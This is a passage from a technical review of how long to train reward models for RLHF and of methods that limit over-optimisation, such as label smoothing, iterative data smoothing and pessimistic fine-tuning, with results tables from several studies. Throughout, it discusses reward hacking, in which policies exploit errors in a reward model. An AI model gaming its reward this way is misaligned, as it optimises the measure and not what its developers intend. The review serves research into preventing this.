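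Reward variance doesn't consistently explain the results either. The reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. Razin and colleagues link high variance to faster learning, which could therefore explain at most two of the three results. Chen and colleagues caution that they used one dataset, small policies and one reward-model architecture.

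Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a simpler version of the same test with seven checkpoints from a single run. Their reward model was a 4-billion-parameter judge that read two short stories, wrote out its reasoning and named the better one. Its training labels came from a 32-billion-parameter gold model, which was trained on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

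The team trained policies with online direct preference optimisation (DPO). The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and an update made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the team discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.

| Judge's training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
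| Accuracy on gold labels | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The judge saved after 250 steps produced a better policy, by the gold model's ratings, than the more accurate judge saved after 300. The last 50 steps must have changed which stories the judge preferred, or which pairs passed the check for consistent verdicts. A wider spread of scores can't explain the difference, because policy training uses only the judge's choice between two stories.

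Each policy in this test trained on 40,000 prompts in batches of 192, or about 208 updates. In the paper's longer runs of about 460 updates, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with this kind of judge reached its highest gold rating around update 320. The shorter runs probably ended before any serious decline, so they measure how much each judge improved the policy but don't test how well the policy would have withstood further optimisation.

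Single measurements in these experiments are also noisy. In one of the longer runs, the policy from a trained judge was 163 Elo points ahead of the policy from an untrained judge at update 450, and 41 points behind at update 460. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. With swings this large, a comparison between two neighbouring checkpoints needs repeated policy runs.

### Extra epochs and PPO in RewardBench 2

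For ordinary scalar reward models, the best evidence on epochs comes from Malik and colleagues, who used 17 of their reward models to train policies with PPO. Every run started from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had only supervised training and averaged 54.1 on nine tests. They also tried best-of-16 sampling with the same starting model on seven tests.

The published results contain four pairs of reward models that differ only in their number of training epochs. The first pair started from a later version of Tulu 3, and the other three started from the same supervised model as the policy.

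| Preference data and learning rate | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu and Skywork, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 64.8 → 68.7 | 51.7 → 52.4 | 59.9 → 59.8 |
| Tulu, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 → 3 | 60.0 → 59.9 | 52.2 → 51.2 | 60.1 → 59.6 |
| Tulu, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 → 3 | 55.6 → 49.8 | 51.5 → 48.0 | 60.7 → 60.2 |
| Skywork, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 49.2 → 50.0 | 58.5 → 57.0 |

The third row is the clearest case of overtraining. Two more epochs at the highest learning rate lowered the benchmark score by 5.8 points and the best-of-16 score by 3.5. The PPO score fell by only half a point, so PPO still improved on the starting score by 6.1 points, compared with 6.6 using the one-epoch reward model.

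Two of the study's reward models have identical listed settings, and their scores differ by 0.6 points on best-of-16 and 0.8 on PPO, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The fall in best-of-16 is therefore almost certainly real, but the fall in PPO could easily be chance.

Still, the PPO score was lower after the extra epochs in all four rows. If epochs made no difference, all four scores would fall about 6% of the time. The largest fall, 1.5 points, came with a reward model whose benchmark and best-of-16 scores had both risen. That model was trained only on Skywork data, while the policy was trained on Tulu prompts. The second epoch may have fitted the reward model more closely to prompts unlike the ones it had to score, but one comparison is weak evidence for that.

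Malik and colleagues report the policy's best intermediate checkpoint across a variety of settings, which could make PPO look more tolerant of overtraining than it is. An overtrained reward model would look harmless if its policy reached the same peak score and then collapsed. One reward model, deliberately trained on reversed preferences, scored 21.9 on the benchmark, below the 25 expected from guessing. Its policy still scored 54.2, almost exactly the starting score, perhaps because the best checkpoint had barely changed from the starting policy.

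Even under this rule, a bad reward model can visibly harm the policy. Another reward model trained on reversed preferences scored 6.1 on the benchmark, and its policy fell to 38.0. The reported scores are realistic for a developer who can follow the same rule by running similar tests on each policy checkpoint, but too optimistic for a team that has to stop policy training without such tests.

The KL coefficient was 0.05, 50 times the value Zhu and colleagues used, although its effect also depends on the spread of each reward model's scores. Even at 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of one response over another by e^20 if the first scores one point higher, so the penalty alone may not have kept the policy close to its start. The PPO learning rate was low, at 3 × 10⁻⁷ and falling, so the runs probably ended well short of the optimal policy. A longer run or a smaller penalty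 might have shown a difference between the two reward models.

The small fall also has a less worrying possible explanation. Best-of-16 takes a single answer to each prompt, so every mistake about which answer is best makes the result worse. PPO averages its updates over many prompts, so isolated mistakes that favour no particular kind of answer partly cancel out. Nine of the reward models started from a Tulu model and were trained on correctly labelled Tulu data, alone or with Skywork data. All nine led to PPO scores between 59.5 and 60.7, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Within that range, ranking skill seems to have had little effect on the best policy PPO found.

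### Equal accuracy, different policies

A policy can get much better or worse without any visible change in its reward model's accuracy. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found this in *SoliReward* with reward models for generated video. Annotators had marked each video as a pass or a fail on qualities such as physical plausibility. The usual loss trains the reward model on pairs of one passing and one failing video, and does not directly limit how much its scores for two passing videos can differ.

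The team added pairs of passing videos and treated them as ties. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

½ × [−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)]

It is lowest when d is zero, so it pulls the scores of good videos together. The team then used GRPO to train HunyuanVideo, Tencent's text-to-video model, on each reward model. They evaluated the results with two automatic measures, one for the fidelity of human figures and one for the quality of motion. Higher scores are better on both.

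| Reward model | Accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Standard loss | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| With ties | 78.3–78.5% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| With ties and a pass/fail penalty | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.115 |

Adding ties raised accuracy by less than a point but more than doubled the gain in human fidelity. Lian and colleagues explain that the standard reward model gave a few passing videos unusually high scores, and the policy learned to imitate whatever features had produced those scores. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 detects a similar problem, in which one correct answer scores far above the others. Long training can also produce such outlying scores, although Lian and colleagues changed the loss rather than the length of training.

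In the last row, the extra penalty trained the reward model to classify each video as a pass or a fail, which reduced the average margin from 3.72 to 2.97. Accuracy hardly changed, but the policy got worse. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the smaller margin. That can't be the whole reason, because GRPO's standardisation would cancel a uniform shrinkage. A more likely explanation is that the penalty pushed the scores towards two values, removing useful differences within each class, whereas the ties only brought the scores of passing videos closer together. A developer could not have told from the accuracy or the average margin which reward model to use.

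Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of generative judge. One reasoned before giving its verdict and was trained with GRPO, and the other answered immediately and was trained to imitate correct verdicts. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. Averaged over all eight, the policies trained with these judges peaked 126 points higher, equivalent to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons.

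The policies trained by reasoning judges also declined more after their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. In one run, the reasoning judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between updates 320 and 460, while the gold model's rating fell from 803 to 501. The gold ratings imply that the earlier policy would beat the later one about 85% of the time.

This result isn't decisive, because the gold model also answers at once and came from the same family of language models, so it may share preferences with the judges that did better. A different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the story from those judges' policies 42 times, which is close to even. One of the policies the gold model rated highest began 94% of its stories with the same line, which human readers might dislike. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format,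 so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself caused the difference.

Gains on validation data can also fail to improve the policy when the data comes from other models. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained three generative reward models, each on answers from a different language model, one of which was the policy. All three improved on validation data from their own source, but the two trained on other models' answers brought no improvement on the final tasks. Razin and colleagues similarly found that scalar reward models were poor at training the policy, and tended to cause reward hacking, when they were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own. A rising validation curve is therefore a reason to continue training only if the validation pairs resemble what the policy will write.

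### When the policy is its own reward model

In ordinary DPO, which trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, no separate reward model exists to be stopped. The method relies on the exact solution for KL-penalised training. Solving that formula for the score gives

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

where π is the policy and π₀ its starting point. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out of the margin. DPO puts this margin into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly, so the policy's own probabilities play the part of the reward model.

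Overconfidence in DPO harms the policy immediately, because widening the margins changes the policy itself. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by e^10, or about 22,000. A margin of 4 means that it has multiplied them by e^40. A separate reward model's margins could widen just as much without affecting any policy until someone used the model, and a developer could rescale its scores first.

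With DPO and similar methods, over-optimisation can set in before the first epoch ends, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), which cites *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* for the finding. If each pair appears only once in an epoch, repetition can't be the cause. Stopping after one epoch therefore doesn't guarantee that DPO avoids over-optimisation, and a developer needs to judge the policy's answers during that epoch.

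This result doesn't transfer directly to separate reward models. A DPO policy drifts away from the answers in its training pairs as it learns, while a scalar reward model trains on the same kinds of answer throughout. A first epoch that damages a DPO policy could therefore be harmless to a reward model trained on the same data.

### The comparison still missing

The studies varied different things and judged their policies in different ways, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

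| Study | What varied | Judge of the policy | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Standard or smoothed labels, each at its lowest held-out loss | 6-billion-parameter gold model | The standard reward model still led to over-optimisation |
| Chen and colleagues | Training steps and accuracy | Reward models with 70–78% accuracy | Moderately accurate reward models did best |
| Malik and colleagues | One to three epochs, in four pairs | Average of nine tests, at the best policy checkpoint | Small falls after PPO, mostly within the noise |
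| Raychev and colleagues, checkpoints | Seven checkpoints of one reasoning judge | 32-billion-parameter gold model | The judge at 250 steps beat the more accurate one at 300 |
| Raychev and colleagues, formats | Reasoning or immediate verdicts | The same gold model | The less accurate format usually produced the better policy |
| Lian and colleagues | Loss with or without ties | Two automatic video measures | Similar accuracy, but a better policy with ties |
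| *Reasoning over mathematical objects* | Source of the training answers | Final tasks | Validation gains on other models' answers didn't carry over |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Length and strength of DPO training | GPT-4 win rates | Decline could begin within the first epoch |

None of these studies saved checkpoints of a Bradley–Terry reward model from before and after its lowest held-out loss, then trained a policy on each for the same long run with the reward scale matched. Raychev and colleagues came closest, but their judge gives verdicts instead of scores and their policy runs were short. Malik and colleagues used scalar reward models but reported only the best point of each policy run.

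To fill the gap, a team could train one reward model for four or five epochs at a constant learning rate, so that early and late checkpoints wouldn't differ in their schedule. Before policy training, it would fit a temperature to each checkpoint on held-out pairs and divide that checkpoint's scores by it. Any remaining difference between policies would come from the order and relative spacing of the scores. A second set of runs with the original scores would show how much harm their wider scale adds. The team would continue every policy run past its peak, publish the whole curve, and have people or an unrelated judge compare the policies' answers.

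The experiment would need repeated runs because the differences may be small. If the 0.8-point gap in RewardBench 2 is a rough guide to the noise, detecting a half-point difference between two checkpoints would take about ten policy runs on each. Five checkpoints would need 50 runs with matched scores, which would take roughly a month on two GPUs at the 12 to 18 hours per run that Singhal and colleagues needed for a 7-billion-parameter model.

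## Changing the labels or the loss so that longer training does less harm

The usual loss always falls as the margin widens, even on a pair with a mistaken label. If a developer removes that incentive by softening the labels or changing the loss, a badly chosen stopping point should do less damage. Several teams have built better reward models this way, but only one tracked the benefit over many epochs.

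### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly doubtful. If d is the margin and ε the amount of doubt, the loss for a pair becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

The slope of this loss with respect to the margin d is σ(d) − (1 − ε), so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability σ(d) is 1 − ε, which is a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε).

| ε | Best predicted probability | Best margin |
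|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 100% | infinite |
| 0.01 | 99% | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 0.27 | 73% | 1.0 |

Smoothing adds almost no compute to training, but it softens every pair's label by the same amount. In the three-armed bandit, where C has one lucky win over A, setting ε to 0.1 limits C's reward lead over A to 2.2. C still ranks first, so best-of-n still chooses it. The labels comparing A and B already disagree at the right rate, but smoothing still lowers A's predicted chance of beating B from 73% to 68%.

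Yang and colleagues got mixed results with ε = 0.1. With 40,000 training pairs, smoothing raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's RewardBench score from 68.2 to 72.1 but lowered a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 64.5 to 61.1. With 400,000 pairs, it left the Mistral score unchanged and raised the Gemma score by 2.4 points. The smoothing formula printed in the paper simplifies to 0.8 times the ordinary loss, which would not limit the margin. This is probably a misprint, but if the code had the same error, the experiment did not test label smoothing.

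### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues vary the smoothing from pair to pair, using the reward model's own predictions. Each epoch has two steps. First, the reward model trains on the current labels in the usual way. Then the label on each pair moves a fraction β′ of the way towards the model's new prediction:

new label = (1 − β′) × old label + β′ × σ(r(A) − r(B))

β′ is unrelated to the KL coefficient β. The team used β′ = 0.7 for its neural networks. If a pair's label is 1 and the model predicts 60% after the first epoch, the label falls to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the prediction is 65% after the second epoch, the label becomes 0.67.

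The method relies on the model learning frequent comparisons faster than rare ones, while all labels move at the same rate. The model reaches the observed win rate on a frequent comparison before the labels have changed much. On a rare one, the labels move towards the model's prediction, which is still near one half, before the model has learned them.

Suppose that in the bandit the labels move a hundredth as fast as the model learns the margin between A and B. The comparison between A and C is 1,000 times rarer, so its label moves ten times as fast as the model learns that margin. Working through the two updates shows that training converges to a 72% chance that A beats B and a 39% chance that C beats A. More training changes neither figure, whereas ordinary training gives C a 90% chance of beating A after 7,400 steps. The method still overestimates C's true chance of 27% and ranks C above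 B, but it keeps A in first place.

Zhu and colleagues' own theory is less favourable. They prove that the method can settle only when all answers have the same score, so endless training would erase every preference. However, their equations use one shared label for all comparisons of the same two answers. As the label on A's wins over B softens from 1 to 0.73, the label on its losses rises from 0 to only 0.27, so the average falls. Under the update rule above, each comparison has its own label, and the labels on wins and losses both approach the same prediction. Their average hardly moves, so training does not erase the preference.

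The bandit is still a loose guide to real reward models, where a "frequent comparison" has to mean a feature that many pairs share. With β′ at 0.7, the original label keeps only 2.7% of its weight after three epochs. If the model gives the preferred answer in a correctly labelled pair only a 40% chance after each of the first two epochs, the label falls to 0.58 and then to 0.45, which favours the wrong answer. The same process can correct mistaken labels, but it may also erase subtle distinctions that a reward model learns late. Like early stopping, it does little to reduce length bias.

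In the experiments, held-out loss fell and then levelled off for all three sizes of reward model, without the early overfitting seen in standard training. Larger models gained more after the first epoch, possibly because their predictions made better labels. The policies trained on the smoothed reward models avoided the over-optimisation described in the previous section.

Zhu and colleagues found that, even with this method, bad labels in one epoch could damage the model, so they restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch. They chose it by validation loss and plotted the loss on separate test data. Their procedure therefore still depended on held-out loss, although they no longer had to end training early. They don't say whether they also restored the best checkpoints for the standard reward models. Doing so might have flattened those curves as well.

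The extra cost is modest. The developer has to store one number per pair and score the training set once more each epoch.

The team also tried multiplying each pair's loss by the model's confidence in its label, instead of changing the label. In theory, this version can settle at the true scores, but in preliminary experiments it overfitted and did worse than the original.

### Penalties on scores and representations

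A developer can also leave the labels alone and add a penalty to the loss. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* used batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which penalises the model when the scores in a batch don't add up to zero. This discourages scores from all shifting in one direction, but it doesn't directly limit the margins between them, since two answers scored 40 and −40 incur no more penalty than two scored 1 and −1. The penalty can therefore affect overconfidence only indirectly, through how it changes the network during training. As noted earlier, Xie and colleagues found that it made no difference to their Gemma model's average on RewardBench.

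Yang and colleagues instead try to protect what the language model learned before it became a reward model. They keep the original output layer that predicts the next word, and place the scoring layer beside it on the same hidden states. The loss becomes

loss = (1 − w) × preference loss + w × text loss

where w is usually 0.01. In the simplest version, which was also the most reliable, the text loss rewards the network for giving the preferred answer a high probability. The hidden states must then remain useful for writing text as well as for scoring it.

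The table shows accuracy in per cent for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, first with the standard loss and then with the text loss added.

| Training pairs | Same source as training data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 66.1 → 69.0 | 65.1 → 71.9 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| 40,000 | 68.8 → 71.5 | 70.3 → 78.7 | 69.1 → 73.0 |
| 400,000 | 72.1 → 73.2 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 71.2 → 73.4 |

The gains were largest on HHH-Alignment, where with 8,000 pairs the standard model scored below a frozen network and the regularised models scored above it. The regularised models in the table also had a larger scoring layer than the standard ones. That can't explain all of the benefit, because a regularised version with the usual single layer also beat the standard model on RewardBench.

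The text loss also improved the policy results. The team trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model and used them for best-of-n, with n up to 405. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the chosen answers gained about 1.5 points in gold score with the text loss and 0.5 without it. In PPO with no KL penalty, the gold score soon fell with the standard reward model but kept rising with the regularised one. When the team reversed 25% of the training labels, the gold score with the regularised model still peaked above 1.0 and did not drop much afterwards. The PPO runs lasted only one pass over 20,000 prompts, so the policy might still have learned to exploit errors in the reward model in a longer run.

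The Bayesian objective that Hong and colleagues proposed in 2026 limits confidence explicitly. For each pair, their reward model outputs a Beta distribution, which spreads its belief over the possible values of the preference probability z. The loss is

loss = −E[log z] + (λ/N) × KL(model's distribution ‖ uniform distribution)

The first term of the loss favours confidence in the label, and the second penalises the model for moving far from complete uncertainty. The team proves that the loss has a single minimum, where the average predicted probability is (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ) and the margin is log(1 + N/λ). Here N is the number of example comparisons placed in the prompt to show the model which kind of answer to prefer. With λ at 0.1, the margin at the minimum is 2.4 with one example and 5.1 with 16.

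For the average prediction, this gives the same target as label smoothing with ε = 1/(2 + N/λ), which is about 8% for one example and 0.6% for 16. A response that won by luck can still rank first by a finite margin, and a policy can still exploit that error, so the finite optimum does not guarantee protection against over-optimisation, although Hong and colleagues say it does.

The penalty did improve the model's ability to match a mixture of preferences. The team reversed a known share of the example comparisons and checked whether the model reversed its own choices the same share of the time. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two shares was 26 percentage points for a Bradley–Terry model trained with examples, 25 for the new objective without its penalty and 10 with it.

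The benefits for accuracy and policy training are less clear. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences between answers, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2% with none. In a mathematics experiment, policies solved 53.8% of a 500-problem test when trained with the new reward model, 51.4% with a Bradley–Terry model and 50.4% with an exact answer checker. Each of these three scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the differences could be due to chance. The Bradley–Terry model was also larger, came from a different model family and was given no worked examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

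### Lowering scores that have little support

A penalty on confidence affects every pair, including those that no policy would exploit. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, aim at the answers that optimisation would select. They start from a finished reward model and fine-tune it with

loss = average score of best-of-64 winners − average score of reference answers + 10 × preference loss

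For each prompt in a batch, a language model writes 64 answers and the current reward model scores them. The update lowers the highest-scoring answer's score relative to an ordinary answer, while the preference loss keeps the reward model consistent with the training pairs. Lowering a high score raises the preference loss more when many training pairs support that score than when few do.

The team tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using 1-billion-parameter models for both the policy and the reward model. An AI judge compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The table gives win rates after PPO, with the KL divergence from the starting policy in brackets.

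| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

The policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed without the KL penalty, while the one trained on the pessimistic reward model did better without it. Their best win rates were almost equal, at 40.2% and 40.8%, although the judge preferred the pessimistic policy's summaries in 57.2% of direct comparisons. Pessimistic training therefore mostly replaced the KL penalty and did not make the policy much better.

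The result is surprising because best-of-64 can move at most about 3.2 in KL divergence from the policy that supplies its answers, while PPO moved 114. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for best-of-n policies that the data cover well, but it doesn't extend to PPO. Something about the fine-tuning must have generalised far beyond the answers it used. The main drawback is having to sample 64 answers per prompt throughout the fine-tuning.

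Because the method starts from a finished reward model, it might be able to repair an overtrained one. Xu and colleagues did not test this.

### Which methods make stopping less important

To show that a method makes early stopping unnecessary, a team has to train well past the usual stopping point and find little harm. Most of these experiments used short training runs of fixed length.

| Method | Length of reward-model training | Evidence on longer training |
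|---|---|---|
| Iterative data smoothing | Several epochs, until the loss levelled off | Held-out loss kept falling, with the best checkpoint restored each epoch |
| Label smoothing, Yang and colleagues | Two epochs | None |
| Text loss on hidden states | Two epochs with LoRA, one with full training | None |
| Sum-to-zero penalty, Xie and colleagues | One epoch | None |
| Bayesian objective | One epoch | None |
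| Pessimistic fine-tuning | One epoch after ordinary training | None |

Direct evidence that a method reduces the harm from longer training exists only for iterative data smoothing, and it comes from small reward models and labels generated by another reward model. There is good evidence that the text loss and pessimistic fine-tuning protect the policy, but a developer who uses either still has to decide how long to train the reward model.

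Label smoothing and the Bayesian objective keep the best margin on the training pairs finite, however long training lasts, but they don't prevent memorisation. A network trained with ε = 0.1 can still learn every mistaken label at 90% confidence. If it were equally confident on new pairs and ranked 70% of them correctly, its held-out loss would be 0.76, worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every pair even odds. Without smoothing the loss could rise much further, so smoothing reduces the harm from stopping late but doesn't remove it.

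### Retraining on fresh answers

All these methods use a fixed set of comparisons, so they can't show the reward model how people judge the new answers that a policy learns to write. In iterated RLHF, the developer collects labels on the latest policy's answers, trains a new reward model and optimises the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process.

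In each round, the policy answered each of 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. The team trained a new reward model of 70 million or 160 million parameters for five epochs, then used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 PPO steps. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the KL penalty did little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. The team repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

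Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and the gold score rose. For most versions, the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Part of that advantage may come from the extra data, since the combined set grows from 1,000 pairs to 4,000.

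In the bandit, a new round of comparisons can correct an overtrained reward model. After 7,400 steps, a policy trained on the raw scores with β at 1 writes C 87% of the time and A 10%. If people then compare 1,000 random pairs of its answers, about 167 pairs will set A against C, and A will win about 122 of those, enough to outweigh C's one lucky win.

Further overtraining makes the correction less informative. After 69,000 steps, the policy writes C 99% of the time, so only about 20 of the 1,000 new pairs would compare A with C, and nearly all the rest would compare C with itself. If the policy never writes A, the new labels can't reveal the mistake.

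Iterated training therefore means choosing a reward model checkpoint in every round instead of once. Each checkpoint only has to withstand the policy training done before the next labels arrive, but it has to be good enough that the policy still produces varied answers for people to compare.

A stopping rule that suited the first round may not suit later ones. When the data from all rounds is combined, five epochs in round four contain four times as many updates as five epochs in round one. The developer also needs new held-out pairs from the latest policy. Wolf and colleagues trained for five epochs in every round, so their experiments don't show how long to train in each one.

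They restarted every reward model from the same base network each round, so the round-four model had seen each first-round pair five times. If they had instead continued training the previous round's model on the combined data, it would have seen those pairs 20 times by round four.

The safest starting point for each round was the original supervised policy, although this limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even though the later reward models were better. A badly chosen reward-model checkpoint in round one can therefore do lasting damage if the developer keeps training the resulting policy.
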